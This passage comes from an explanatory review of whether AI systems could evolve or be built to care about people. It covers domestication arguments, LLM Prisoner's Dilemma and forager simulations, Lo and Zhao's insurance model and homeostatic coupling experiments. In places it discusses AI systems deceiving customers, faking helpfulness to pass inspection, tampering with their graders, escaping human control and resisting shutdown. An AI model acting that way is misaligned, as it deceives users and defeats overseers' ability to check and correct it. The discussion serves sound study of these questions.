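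Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people also breed fighting dogs and may build machines to kill. Breeding can also leave wild instincts in place. In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter version of the argument, Boudry (2025) notes that cattle still struggle for their lives after thousands of years of domestication. He thinks this comparison may exaggerate the difficulty with AI, which has no wild ancestors and so no inherited instincts for developers to overcome.

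Hendrycks would answer that competition pushes developers towards dangerous systems whatever they intend. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where rival airlines became safer because passengers and regulators demanded it. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has many more uses than an aeroplane and that its developers understand it less well. On the second point, they reply that breeders produced tame animals without knowing anything about genes.

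A breeder can see a dog bite, though, whereas a company that keeps its most profitable system may not know that the system makes money by deceiving customers. People would then select for deception unintentionally, even if they controlled every copy. Boudry and Friederich reply that a machine that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness began. That is true, but selection never explains how a trait first appears. Training could produce a little deception by chance, and customers could reward it. Their better reply is that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect such a trait to build up over many generations without developers noticing and acting. The dispute therefore depends largely on what developers can detect.

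Both sides agree that if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for money and computing power, selection could well make these feral systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent systems might instead plan their own development. That would prevent blind selection, but a system that cared nothing for people would have no more reason to make itself care than the self-sufficient stamp collector had.

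### Learning from human text

A large language model first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of human writing. The collection includes letters of condolence, appeals for famine relief and arguments about what we owe to strangers. The writers had evolved minds, so a model might acquire some products of human evolution without evolving itself. One participant in an online discussion of human niceness made a similar point about studying how people learn to care, noting that the Wright brothers learned from birds without having to evolve them again.

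A network can't imagine its own toe hurting, but it can learn from a vast number of descriptions of what people felt and did when theirs hurt. This partly answers the argument about the missing shortcut. Yudkowsky and Soares mention text only briefly. They think universal kindness is much less likely to arise on its own in an AI trained on human text and artificial problems than in an alien society, because the AI would arrive at its goals by a different route. They may be right, but they offer no separate evidence about what an AI can learn from text.

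A language model can predict a motive without having it. Its training text includes threats, frauds and propaganda, so to predict well it must be able to continue a swindler's letter as well as a nurse's. Developers then train the model further by rewarding some answers over others, until it usually writes as a considerate assistant would. This further training might produce concern for others, or only a more consistent imitation of it.

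A model motivated by concern for others would be a psychological altruist, while an imitator would aim only to write what a kind person would write. The two would write much the same things in ordinary conversations, but they should differ when kind words don't help. If a hungry person couldn't use the advice she got, a model that cared about her would look for another way to get her fed, even if nobody was going to read its answer.

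A machine that imitates human concern for others might actually be motivated by that concern if it still acts the same way in unfamiliar situations and at the expense of its other goals. Children also learn kindness partly by copying, and we don't conclude that they are pretending when they are kind as adults. Whether the machine would also feel anything is a separate question, and we might not be able to tell from its behaviour.

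### Language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested how models cooperate when future meetings become less likely. They entered models from Google and OpenAI in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against ten standard strategies, including tit for tat. Two players who cooperated got 3 points each, and two who refused got 1 each. If only one refused, it got 5 and the other got nothing. Each tournament began with two copies of every player. All 24 played one another, the more successful types increased in number, and this continued for five phases.

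The researchers told the models the chance that a match would end after each round. In this game, tit for tat can resist players who always refuse to cooperate only if the chance of another round is above one half. Cooperation could therefore benefit a player when the chance of ending was 10 or 25 per cent, but not when it was 75 per cent. The table shows how often the two more advanced models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, cooperated.

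| Chance of ending after each round | Google's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

In the shortest matches, Google's model almost stopped cooperating and grew from 2 copies to 16. OpenAI's model died out by the third phase.

OpenAI's model seems to have followed nearly the same rule whatever the length of the match. After a partner exploited it, it cooperated again 16 per cent of the time in the longest matches, 19 per cent in the middle ones and 17 per cent in the shortest. Very short matches consist mostly of opening moves, on which it usually cooperated, so its overall cooperation rate could rise without any change in how it played. The overall rates are therefore weak evidence that one model was selfish and the other became kinder as kindness became less advantageous.

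The models also explained each move. In one explanation from the shortest matches, OpenAI's model wrote that cooperating "could foster trust and potentially lead to more cooperative rounds". This reason is self-interested, and it is a poor one when the match will probably end at once. The behaviour looks more like a habit suited to long relationships, like the habits that Peysakhovich and Rand's participants carried into one-off games. However, a written explanation may not reveal what caused the move.

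The experiment shows that two models trained on human text can respond very differently to the same incentives, so text alone doesn't determine how a model treats others. But it provides little evidence about concern for others. Both models were instructed to maximise their own scores, so a model that refused to cooperate was following instructions, and cooperation benefited nobody because the points had no use outside the game. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small models that newer ones have since replaced.

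### One model in four moral characters

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a band of prehistoric foragers in which a language model, GPT-5 mini, controlled each character. The researchers' instructions gave each character one of four moral types. Selfish characters cared only about themselves, though they did reproduce, and kin-focused ones also cared about their families. Reciprocal characters cared about those who shared their moral concern, and universal ones cared about everybody. The characters gathered plants, hunted, talked, shared food, robbed and fought, and their offspring inherited their type.

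The researchers ran 20 simulations, starting each with two characters of every type. For each type, they counted the runs in which some members were still alive after 80 steps.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
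| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Kin-focused characters did best when food was plentiful, partly because they took help from universal characters and spent their own surplus on their children. When characters couldn't see each other's types, reciprocal characters sometimes mistook a cooperative neighbour for a selfish one, while universal characters helped without having to judge a neighbour's type. When food was scarce, selfish characters sometimes killed one another.

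Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness in every setting. Their counts support this only weakly. Selfish characters did as well as reciprocal ones in the first setting and better than kin-focused ones in the next two. They also write that universal characters led when there was less time to talk, but reciprocal ones survived in more of those runs. With four runs per setting, a type with an even chance of surviving each run would survive all four one time in sixteen.

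The study is more informative about imitation. Another model correctly identified the characters' types from their behaviour 89 per cent of the time, so GPT-5 mini could act as a devoted parent, a universal altruist or a robber, depending on its instructions. Any concern it had for others didn't stop it from playing the robber, although nobody real was hurt. A model's kindness in a role is therefore weak evidence that it cares about anyone. Its kindness as an everyday assistant might be another role or something more stable, and we can't tell which from this experiment. A better test would give a model a stable goal that conflicted with someone's welfare, with no instruction to be kind and no reason to think anyone was checking, and measure whether it still helped.

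### Which human values to pass on

Even if training on human writing could give a machine human values, people would have to choose among them, since that writing expresses xenophobia as well as pity. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, point out that many technical proposals would make AI systems do what people prefer. They ask what developers should do if evolutionary debunking arguments discredit some of those preferences.

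Some debunking arguments target only particular moral beliefs. If one undermined the belief that human beings matter more than other creatures, developers might not know how to weigh people's interests against a machine's. Dearnaley challenges an intuition that favors machines, claiming that sympathy for them is a category error. Developers could try to correct a debunked value, leave it out of the machine, or use the machine only where that value made no difference.

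A global argument may leave none of these options. If its most ambitious form is right, all our values are discredited and we can't repair them. Developers couldn't solve the problem by telling the machine to follow whichever moral theory is true, because the decision to give that instruction is also a value judgement. Dale and Saad suggest that global arguments are the least plausible kind, because an argument against so many beliefs at once may be easier to reject than to accept.

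Even a bad argument that evolution discredits our concern for others could leave machines without that concern. A developer with misleading evidence that her values are worthless should hesitate to build them into a machine. A machine that already cares about people might also stop caring after reading that such concern is an evolutionary leftover.

Dale and Saad favour a *moral parliament*, in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be correct. The delegates bargain and vote, and the machine follows the result. Suppose that 40 of 100 seats go to impartial concern for everyone, 40 to views that put one's own group first, and 20 to views based on rights and duties. If a local debunking argument halves our confidence in the group-first views, the seats become 50, 25 and 25. The group-first delegates still have some influence, and might support famine relief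 in return for letting parents favour their own children.

A global argument that halved our confidence in all three views would leave each view's share of the seats unchanged. A machine that followed the parliament would therefore have no reason to abandon its concern for people merely because someone showed that every human value had evolved. But somebody has to assign the initial seats, and the most ambitious debunking argument would discredit that person's judgement too. The machine would also need a motive to follow the vote, which the parliament can't supply.

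## Whether dependence or vulnerability would keep artificial minds helpful

A machine that needs people might have a motive to help them, which a moral parliament can't supply. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested this in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that machines would one day rule the earth and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. He thought they would treat us kindly because they would need us to build, feed and repair them.

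Butler expected this dependence to last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, which he thought was a remote prospect. He did not trust the machines' kindness either, and he ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

His comparison with farm animals is also less comforting than he made it sound. A farmer who needs a flock has a reason to keep sheep alive, but not to let any particular sheep grow old. Under Roberts's rule, a machine would likewise have a stake only in the people whose survival affected its own.

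### Helpfulness as insurance

Competition between machines could also select against helping people. Suppose one machine cures a disease among the people who maintain all machines. The others benefit just as much and give up nothing, so the machine that helped falls behind. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, who study finance at MIT, use the logic of insurance to explain when selection would still favour helping people.

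In their model, an *instance* is a fixed amount of computing, enough to run one copy of a system. Instances that share an inherited policy form a *lineage*, such as one company's family of models. A *generation* is one cycle of training and release, which takes months to a year. In each generation, an instance either puts all its resources into making more copies or helps by spending a fraction c of its resources on a service to people. The lineage passes on f, the probability that an instance helps.

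In a normal generation, a self-serving instance leaves m successors and a helpful one leaves m(1 − c). But with probability p, a failure hits every copy at once, because they share software and hardware. People then restore a helpful instance with probability a and a self-serving one with probability 1 − a, and each restoration adds H successors. The lineage's own repairs add A successors for every instance, whether helpful or self-serving.

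Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a lineage that doubles nineteen times and then loses everything has nothing. Selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth:

G(f) = p ln[(1 − a)H + A + f(2a − 1)H] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − cf)].

Helping more often raises the first term, which covers failures, and lowers the second, which covers normal generations. Suppose failures come once in twenty generations, helping uses a tenth of an instance's resources, and people restore every helpful instance and no others. Also suppose the lineage can't repair itself, m is 2 and H is 1. The table gives the growth of four lineages.

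| How often instances help | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a failure | Average log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | × 2.00 | × 0 | Dies out at the first failure |
| 10% | × 1.98 | × 0.1 | 0.534 |
| 50% | × 1.90 | × 0.5 | 0.575 |
| Always | × 1.80 | × 1 | 0.558 |

With these figures, the best value of f is p/c, or one half. Suppose three lineages start at the same size. After twenty generations with one failure, the lineage that helps half the time is 1.4 times as large as the one that always helps and 2.3 times as large as the one that helps a tenth of the time.

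Like the vampire bats' shared meals, this kind of help is not biologically altruistic, because it increases the lineage's own long-run growth. The model also doesn't require a machine to want anything.

### Accuracy and self-repair

The insurance works only if people can tell which instances have helped. If they restored helpful and self-serving instances equally often, helping would bring no advantage. When people offer only restoration, selection favours some helpfulness if and only if

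a > [(1 − p)c(1 + A/H) + p] ÷ [(1 − p)c + 2p].

In the example, people must be more than 74 per cent accurate. If failures came once in fifty generations, that threshold would rise to 86 per cent, because rarer failures make insurance less valuable.

The lineage must also remain bad enough at repairing itself. Writing r for 2a − 1, the same condition sets a limit on self-repair:

A/H < rp ÷ [(1 − p)c] − (1 − a).

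With perfect accuracy, helpfulness in the example disappears once the lineage can repair itself about half as well as people can (a limit of 0.53), even though human help is still worth having. Hendrycks expected reciprocity to end when people had too little to offer, but here it ends sooner. The next table shows how often selection favours helping at different levels of accuracy and self-repair.

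| Accuracy | A/H = 0 | A/H = 0.1 | A/H = 0.3 | A/H = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 40.5% | 21.5% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 38.1% | 26.3% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 80% | 18.3% | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People could also reward helpful instances in normal generations. Suppose each reward is worth a fraction B of normal growth, and people give rewards as accurately as they restore. Selection then favours always helping if rB ≥ c, where c is what helping uses up. Lo and Zhao compare this with Hamilton's rule. Like relatedness, r measures how far the benefit favours helpers over non-helpers, in this case because helpful instances are more likely to be rewarded. Accuracy of 75 per cent gives an r of 0.5, the same as for full siblings, so the reward must be worth at least twice what helping uses up.

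In Hamilton's rule, though, the benefit goes to a relative, while under this rule it comes back to the helper. The condition is therefore more like the one for reputation, q > c/b, where people keep track of who has helped.

### How the incentive erodes

Lineages can invest in their own repairs. In the example with perfect accuracy, each unit of resources spent on helping people brings 10 units of extra restoration. If a unit spent on self-repair brought 9, selection would still favour helping people half the time. If it brought 11, selection would favour a lineage that never helped and spent the same 5 per cent of its resources on repairing itself. A small improvement in technology could therefore end the helping completely.

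Growth in the number of machines can also remove the incentive to help, even without new technology. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of instances, and at first the lineage repairs itself a tenth as well as people can. Once the population grows a little more than fivefold, each instance's chance of being restored by people is too small to make helping worthwhile. At the growth rates above, this takes three generations without a failure. A later failure can shrink the population and bring the incentive back, but only temporarily if the population can keep growing without people.

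People may also stop checking which systems are helpful. Checking takes effort, and everyone may benefit from the result, so people who leave it to others do better than those who do it. In Lo and Zhao's model, the people who don't check gradually replace those who do. Checking can survive if checkers keep part of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people already check. The model treats checking as an inherited human trait, which would take many human generations to disappear. Ordinary free riding is much faster, since a customer can choose the cheapest service today and hope that somebody else has checked it. A tax-funded public body could reduce this problem.

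Punishing self-serving systems can fail to favour helpful ones if the penalty is too small or too large. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking helpfulness by 15 per cent, and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Inspectors wrongly punish one real helper in ten. Real helpfulness does best only if the penalty reduces growth by between about 12 and 56 per cent. A smaller penalty doesn't deter self-serving systems, and a larger one favours fakes, which Lo and Zhao assume always pass inspection.

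Fakes would not always pass in practice, but AI systems do try to fool their examiners. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which much of the activity of about 1,200 AI agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

Helpfulness that depends on punishment can also fade once the punishment stops. If people then restored all systems equally and helping reduced growth by 5 per cent, the size of a lineage that always helped, relative to a self-serving one, would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 AI generations. The same calculation gave human helpers 915 generations, but Lo and Zhao expect between 25 and 120 AI generations to pass in a single human one.

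### When some helpfulness is not enough

Selection might preserve some helpfulness, but less than people need to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful acts increase human population growth, that self-serving acts reduce it, and that both effects strengthen as the number of machines per person rises. If these effects have no upper limit and a self-serving act does as much harm as a helpful act does good, people survive only if at least half of what the machines do is helpful. If a self-serving act does twice as much harm, the required share is two thirds.

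With 90 per cent accuracy and a lineage that repairs itself a tenth as well as people can, selection favours machines that help 26 per cent of the time. These machines could easily multiply without human help, so they would increasingly outnumber people, and the human population would decline towards zero even though about a quarter of what the machines did would still be helpful.

Complete dependence gives people some protection even when machines help too little. If the machines can't repair themselves at all, and people become less able to restore them as the human population shrinks, each failure does the machines more damage. They then do less harm, and people can recover. Butler was partly right about this, although the machines' weakness protects people here, rather than their kindness.

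For machines with some ability to repair themselves, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with people's capacity to restore machines rising and falling with the human population. In 52 per cent of them, helpfulness rose within ten human generations to above the level people needed. Early failures could help people by slowing the machines down while the human population and its capacity to restore them were still growing.

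### Whether AI systems reproduce and compete

All these results assume that AI systems reproduce, that their successors inherit their behaviour, and that the more successful lineages displace the rest. Butler noticed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point when they call today's systems domesticated. A company decides which system to run on its computers, and it can retrain that system to copy a rival's behaviour. If developers change a system's policy whenever they like, its growth in one generation is weak evidence of how its successors will behave.

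Selection may also be too slow to matter. In three of Lo and Zhao's simulations, populations took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close to the level of helpfulness that selection favoured. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is 12 to 45 human generations. People and machines seem unlikely to keep dealing with each other in the same way for that long.

The failures in the model differ from most software failures so far. After an ordinary outage, a company restarts its system from stored copies whether or not each copy had been helpful, so the restoration gives no incentive to help. A closer parallel might be a scandal that affects every copy of a system at once, after which customers return only to companies that treated them well.

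Copies of one system may also all behave the same way. The lineage then can't hedge by mixing helpful and self-serving instances, so selection favours helping either always or never. With perfect accuracy and failures once in twenty generations, the limit on self-repair falls from 0.53 to about 0.16. Coordination would therefore make a dependent lineage more helpful, but its helpfulness would end at a lower level of self-repair.

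Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of parameter values for a lineage that could not repair itself. Selection favoured enough helpfulness for human survival in 2.4 per cent of them, or 36.4 per cent if people also gave rewards worth a fifth of normal growth. They warn that these figures are not probabilities, because nobody knows the real values. The paper is still a draft, and ChatGPT and Claude derived some of its results. Readers can check the central formula with basic calculus.

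The model is most useful as an argument against relying on dependence alone. Because it doesn't represent concern for anyone, it gives no reason to expect a machine to keep helping once the benefits stop.

### Machines with something to lose

Some neuroscientists think machines lack such concern because nothing can go badly for them. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed that intelligent machines should have their own goal of self-preservation. Homeostasis is the process by which living things keep their temperature, energy and other internal states within the range they need to survive. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio want to build robots that can sense threats to their own existence, and expect these robots to develop something like feelings to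 guide their behaviour.

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, applied this idea to how machines treat others. They argued that work on artificial empathy has focused on recognising and displaying emotions while neglecting feeling, and so encourages sociopathic behaviour. USC Dornsife, the college that publicised the work, added that human sociopaths at least fear pain and death for themselves, a restraint AI lacks. The group proposed making machines vulnerable as well as empathic.

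But a creature that can suffer may still care only about its own suffering. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested what else it would need to care about another's. In the simplest simulation, one agent has food and its partner has none. Each is either well fed or hungry, and a well-fed agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry at each step. The agent with food can eat, which keeps it well fed, or pass the food to its partner. It learns by trial and error and is rewarded for reducing its own *drive*, which is 0.05 when it is well fed and 3.00 when it is hungry.

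Agents that responded only to their own hunger almost never shared food, even when they could observe their partner's hunger. Sharing became common only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, so that the partner's hunger raised the total drive the agent was trying to reduce. With this coupling, agents that could not see their partner's state passed food very often, while those that could see it were better at giving food when the partner was hungry.

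The coupling works as a stake in Roberts's sense. When a well-fed agent passes food to a hungry partner, the partner's drive falls by 2.94. Half of that counts for the agent, so it gains 1.47. The agent also runs a 10 per cent risk of becoming hungry itself, an expected loss of 0.29. If it considered only that step, the agent would share with any coupling above one tenth.

The pattern held when agents had to carry food to their partners, and when both could move around a field and accidents sometimes left one unable to move until the other fed it. Yoshida and Man also removed the agents' direct access to their partners' states. Each agent learned how its own states showed in its outward expressions, then used what it had learned to interpret its partner's expressions. In the version where agents carried food, pairs lasted about 350 steps on average if the agent only inferred its partner's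 state, 2,147 if the inference affected its own drive, and up to 2,812 if it did both. Interpreting a partner this way is close to the shortcut that Yudkowsky and Soares think produced the human wince. It depends on the two agents having similar bodies, so a machine might learn very little about our distress from its own signs of distress.

In these simulations, neither vulnerability nor knowledge of another's need was enough to produce help. The results don't show that vulnerability is necessary, because every agent could go hungry. An agent that could never go hungry, and whose reward depended only on its partner's state, should learn to pass the food every time. The coupled agents did help, but this is less surprising than it sounds, because Yoshida and Man rewarded them for keeping their partners fed.

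An agent that can change itself may not keep the coupling to its partner. A hungry partner adds 1.5 to the agent's drive, and the agent could remove most of that by feeding the partner or all of it by removing the coupling. An agent whose only goal was a low drive would therefore have reason to remove the coupling.

### When self-preservation competes with care

A machine with something to lose may protect itself at other people's expense. Even Yoshida and Man's coupled agents gave their own hunger twice the weight of their partner's, so if both were hungry and there was one meal, an agent that considered only the current step would eat it. A robot that feared being switched off might resist people who needed to switch it off. Giving others' welfare more weight than the robot's own could prevent this, but its vulnerability would then contribute little to its concern for them.

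A machine that people could destroy would also have Hobbes's reason to keep the peace with them, fear of being destroyed, but it would have an equally good reason to make itself invulnerable.

The machine's welfare also matters. The review *Artificial consciousness* describes a proposal to stop research on conscious machines until 2050, because such machines might be able to suffer. Making a machine suffer to protect people would be hard to justify if it could help them reliably without being able to suffer.

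### Hinton's mothers

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that any intelligent AI able to act for itself would soon try to stay alive and gain more control. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that his solution was to give machines "maternal instincts". The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

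Butler expected the stronger party to be kind because it needed the weaker one. A mother can survive without her baby, yet she may risk her life for it. But a baby controls its mother only because she already cares about it, so Hinton's comparison of machines to mothers describes the motive machines should have without explaining how to produce it. According to Entrepreneur, Hinton said he did not know how to produce it technically.

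Hinton also said that most such machines would not want to remove the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. The donor has the same reason for refusing the pill that would end her concern for strangers, and gradual change could undermine the machines' reason as it could hers.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of his own. LeCun wanted developers to build fixed objectives and guardrails into machines, including empathy and submission to humans. According to illuminem, Hinton thought making machines submit was misguided. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to the comparison with mothers and said AI should preserve human dignity and agency.

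Li's objection seems the most important, because mothers also decide what their children may do. Parents normally give up this authority as their children grow up, but people might never catch up with machines far more intelligent than them. Babies also can't correct a mother who misunderstands what is good for them.

According to TechCentral.ie (2026), Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". In Lo and Zhao's model, people keep machines helpful by choosing which ones to restore, and they could not do that with a machine they could not dismiss. If the machine's concern for them were false or misguided, they would have no other protection.
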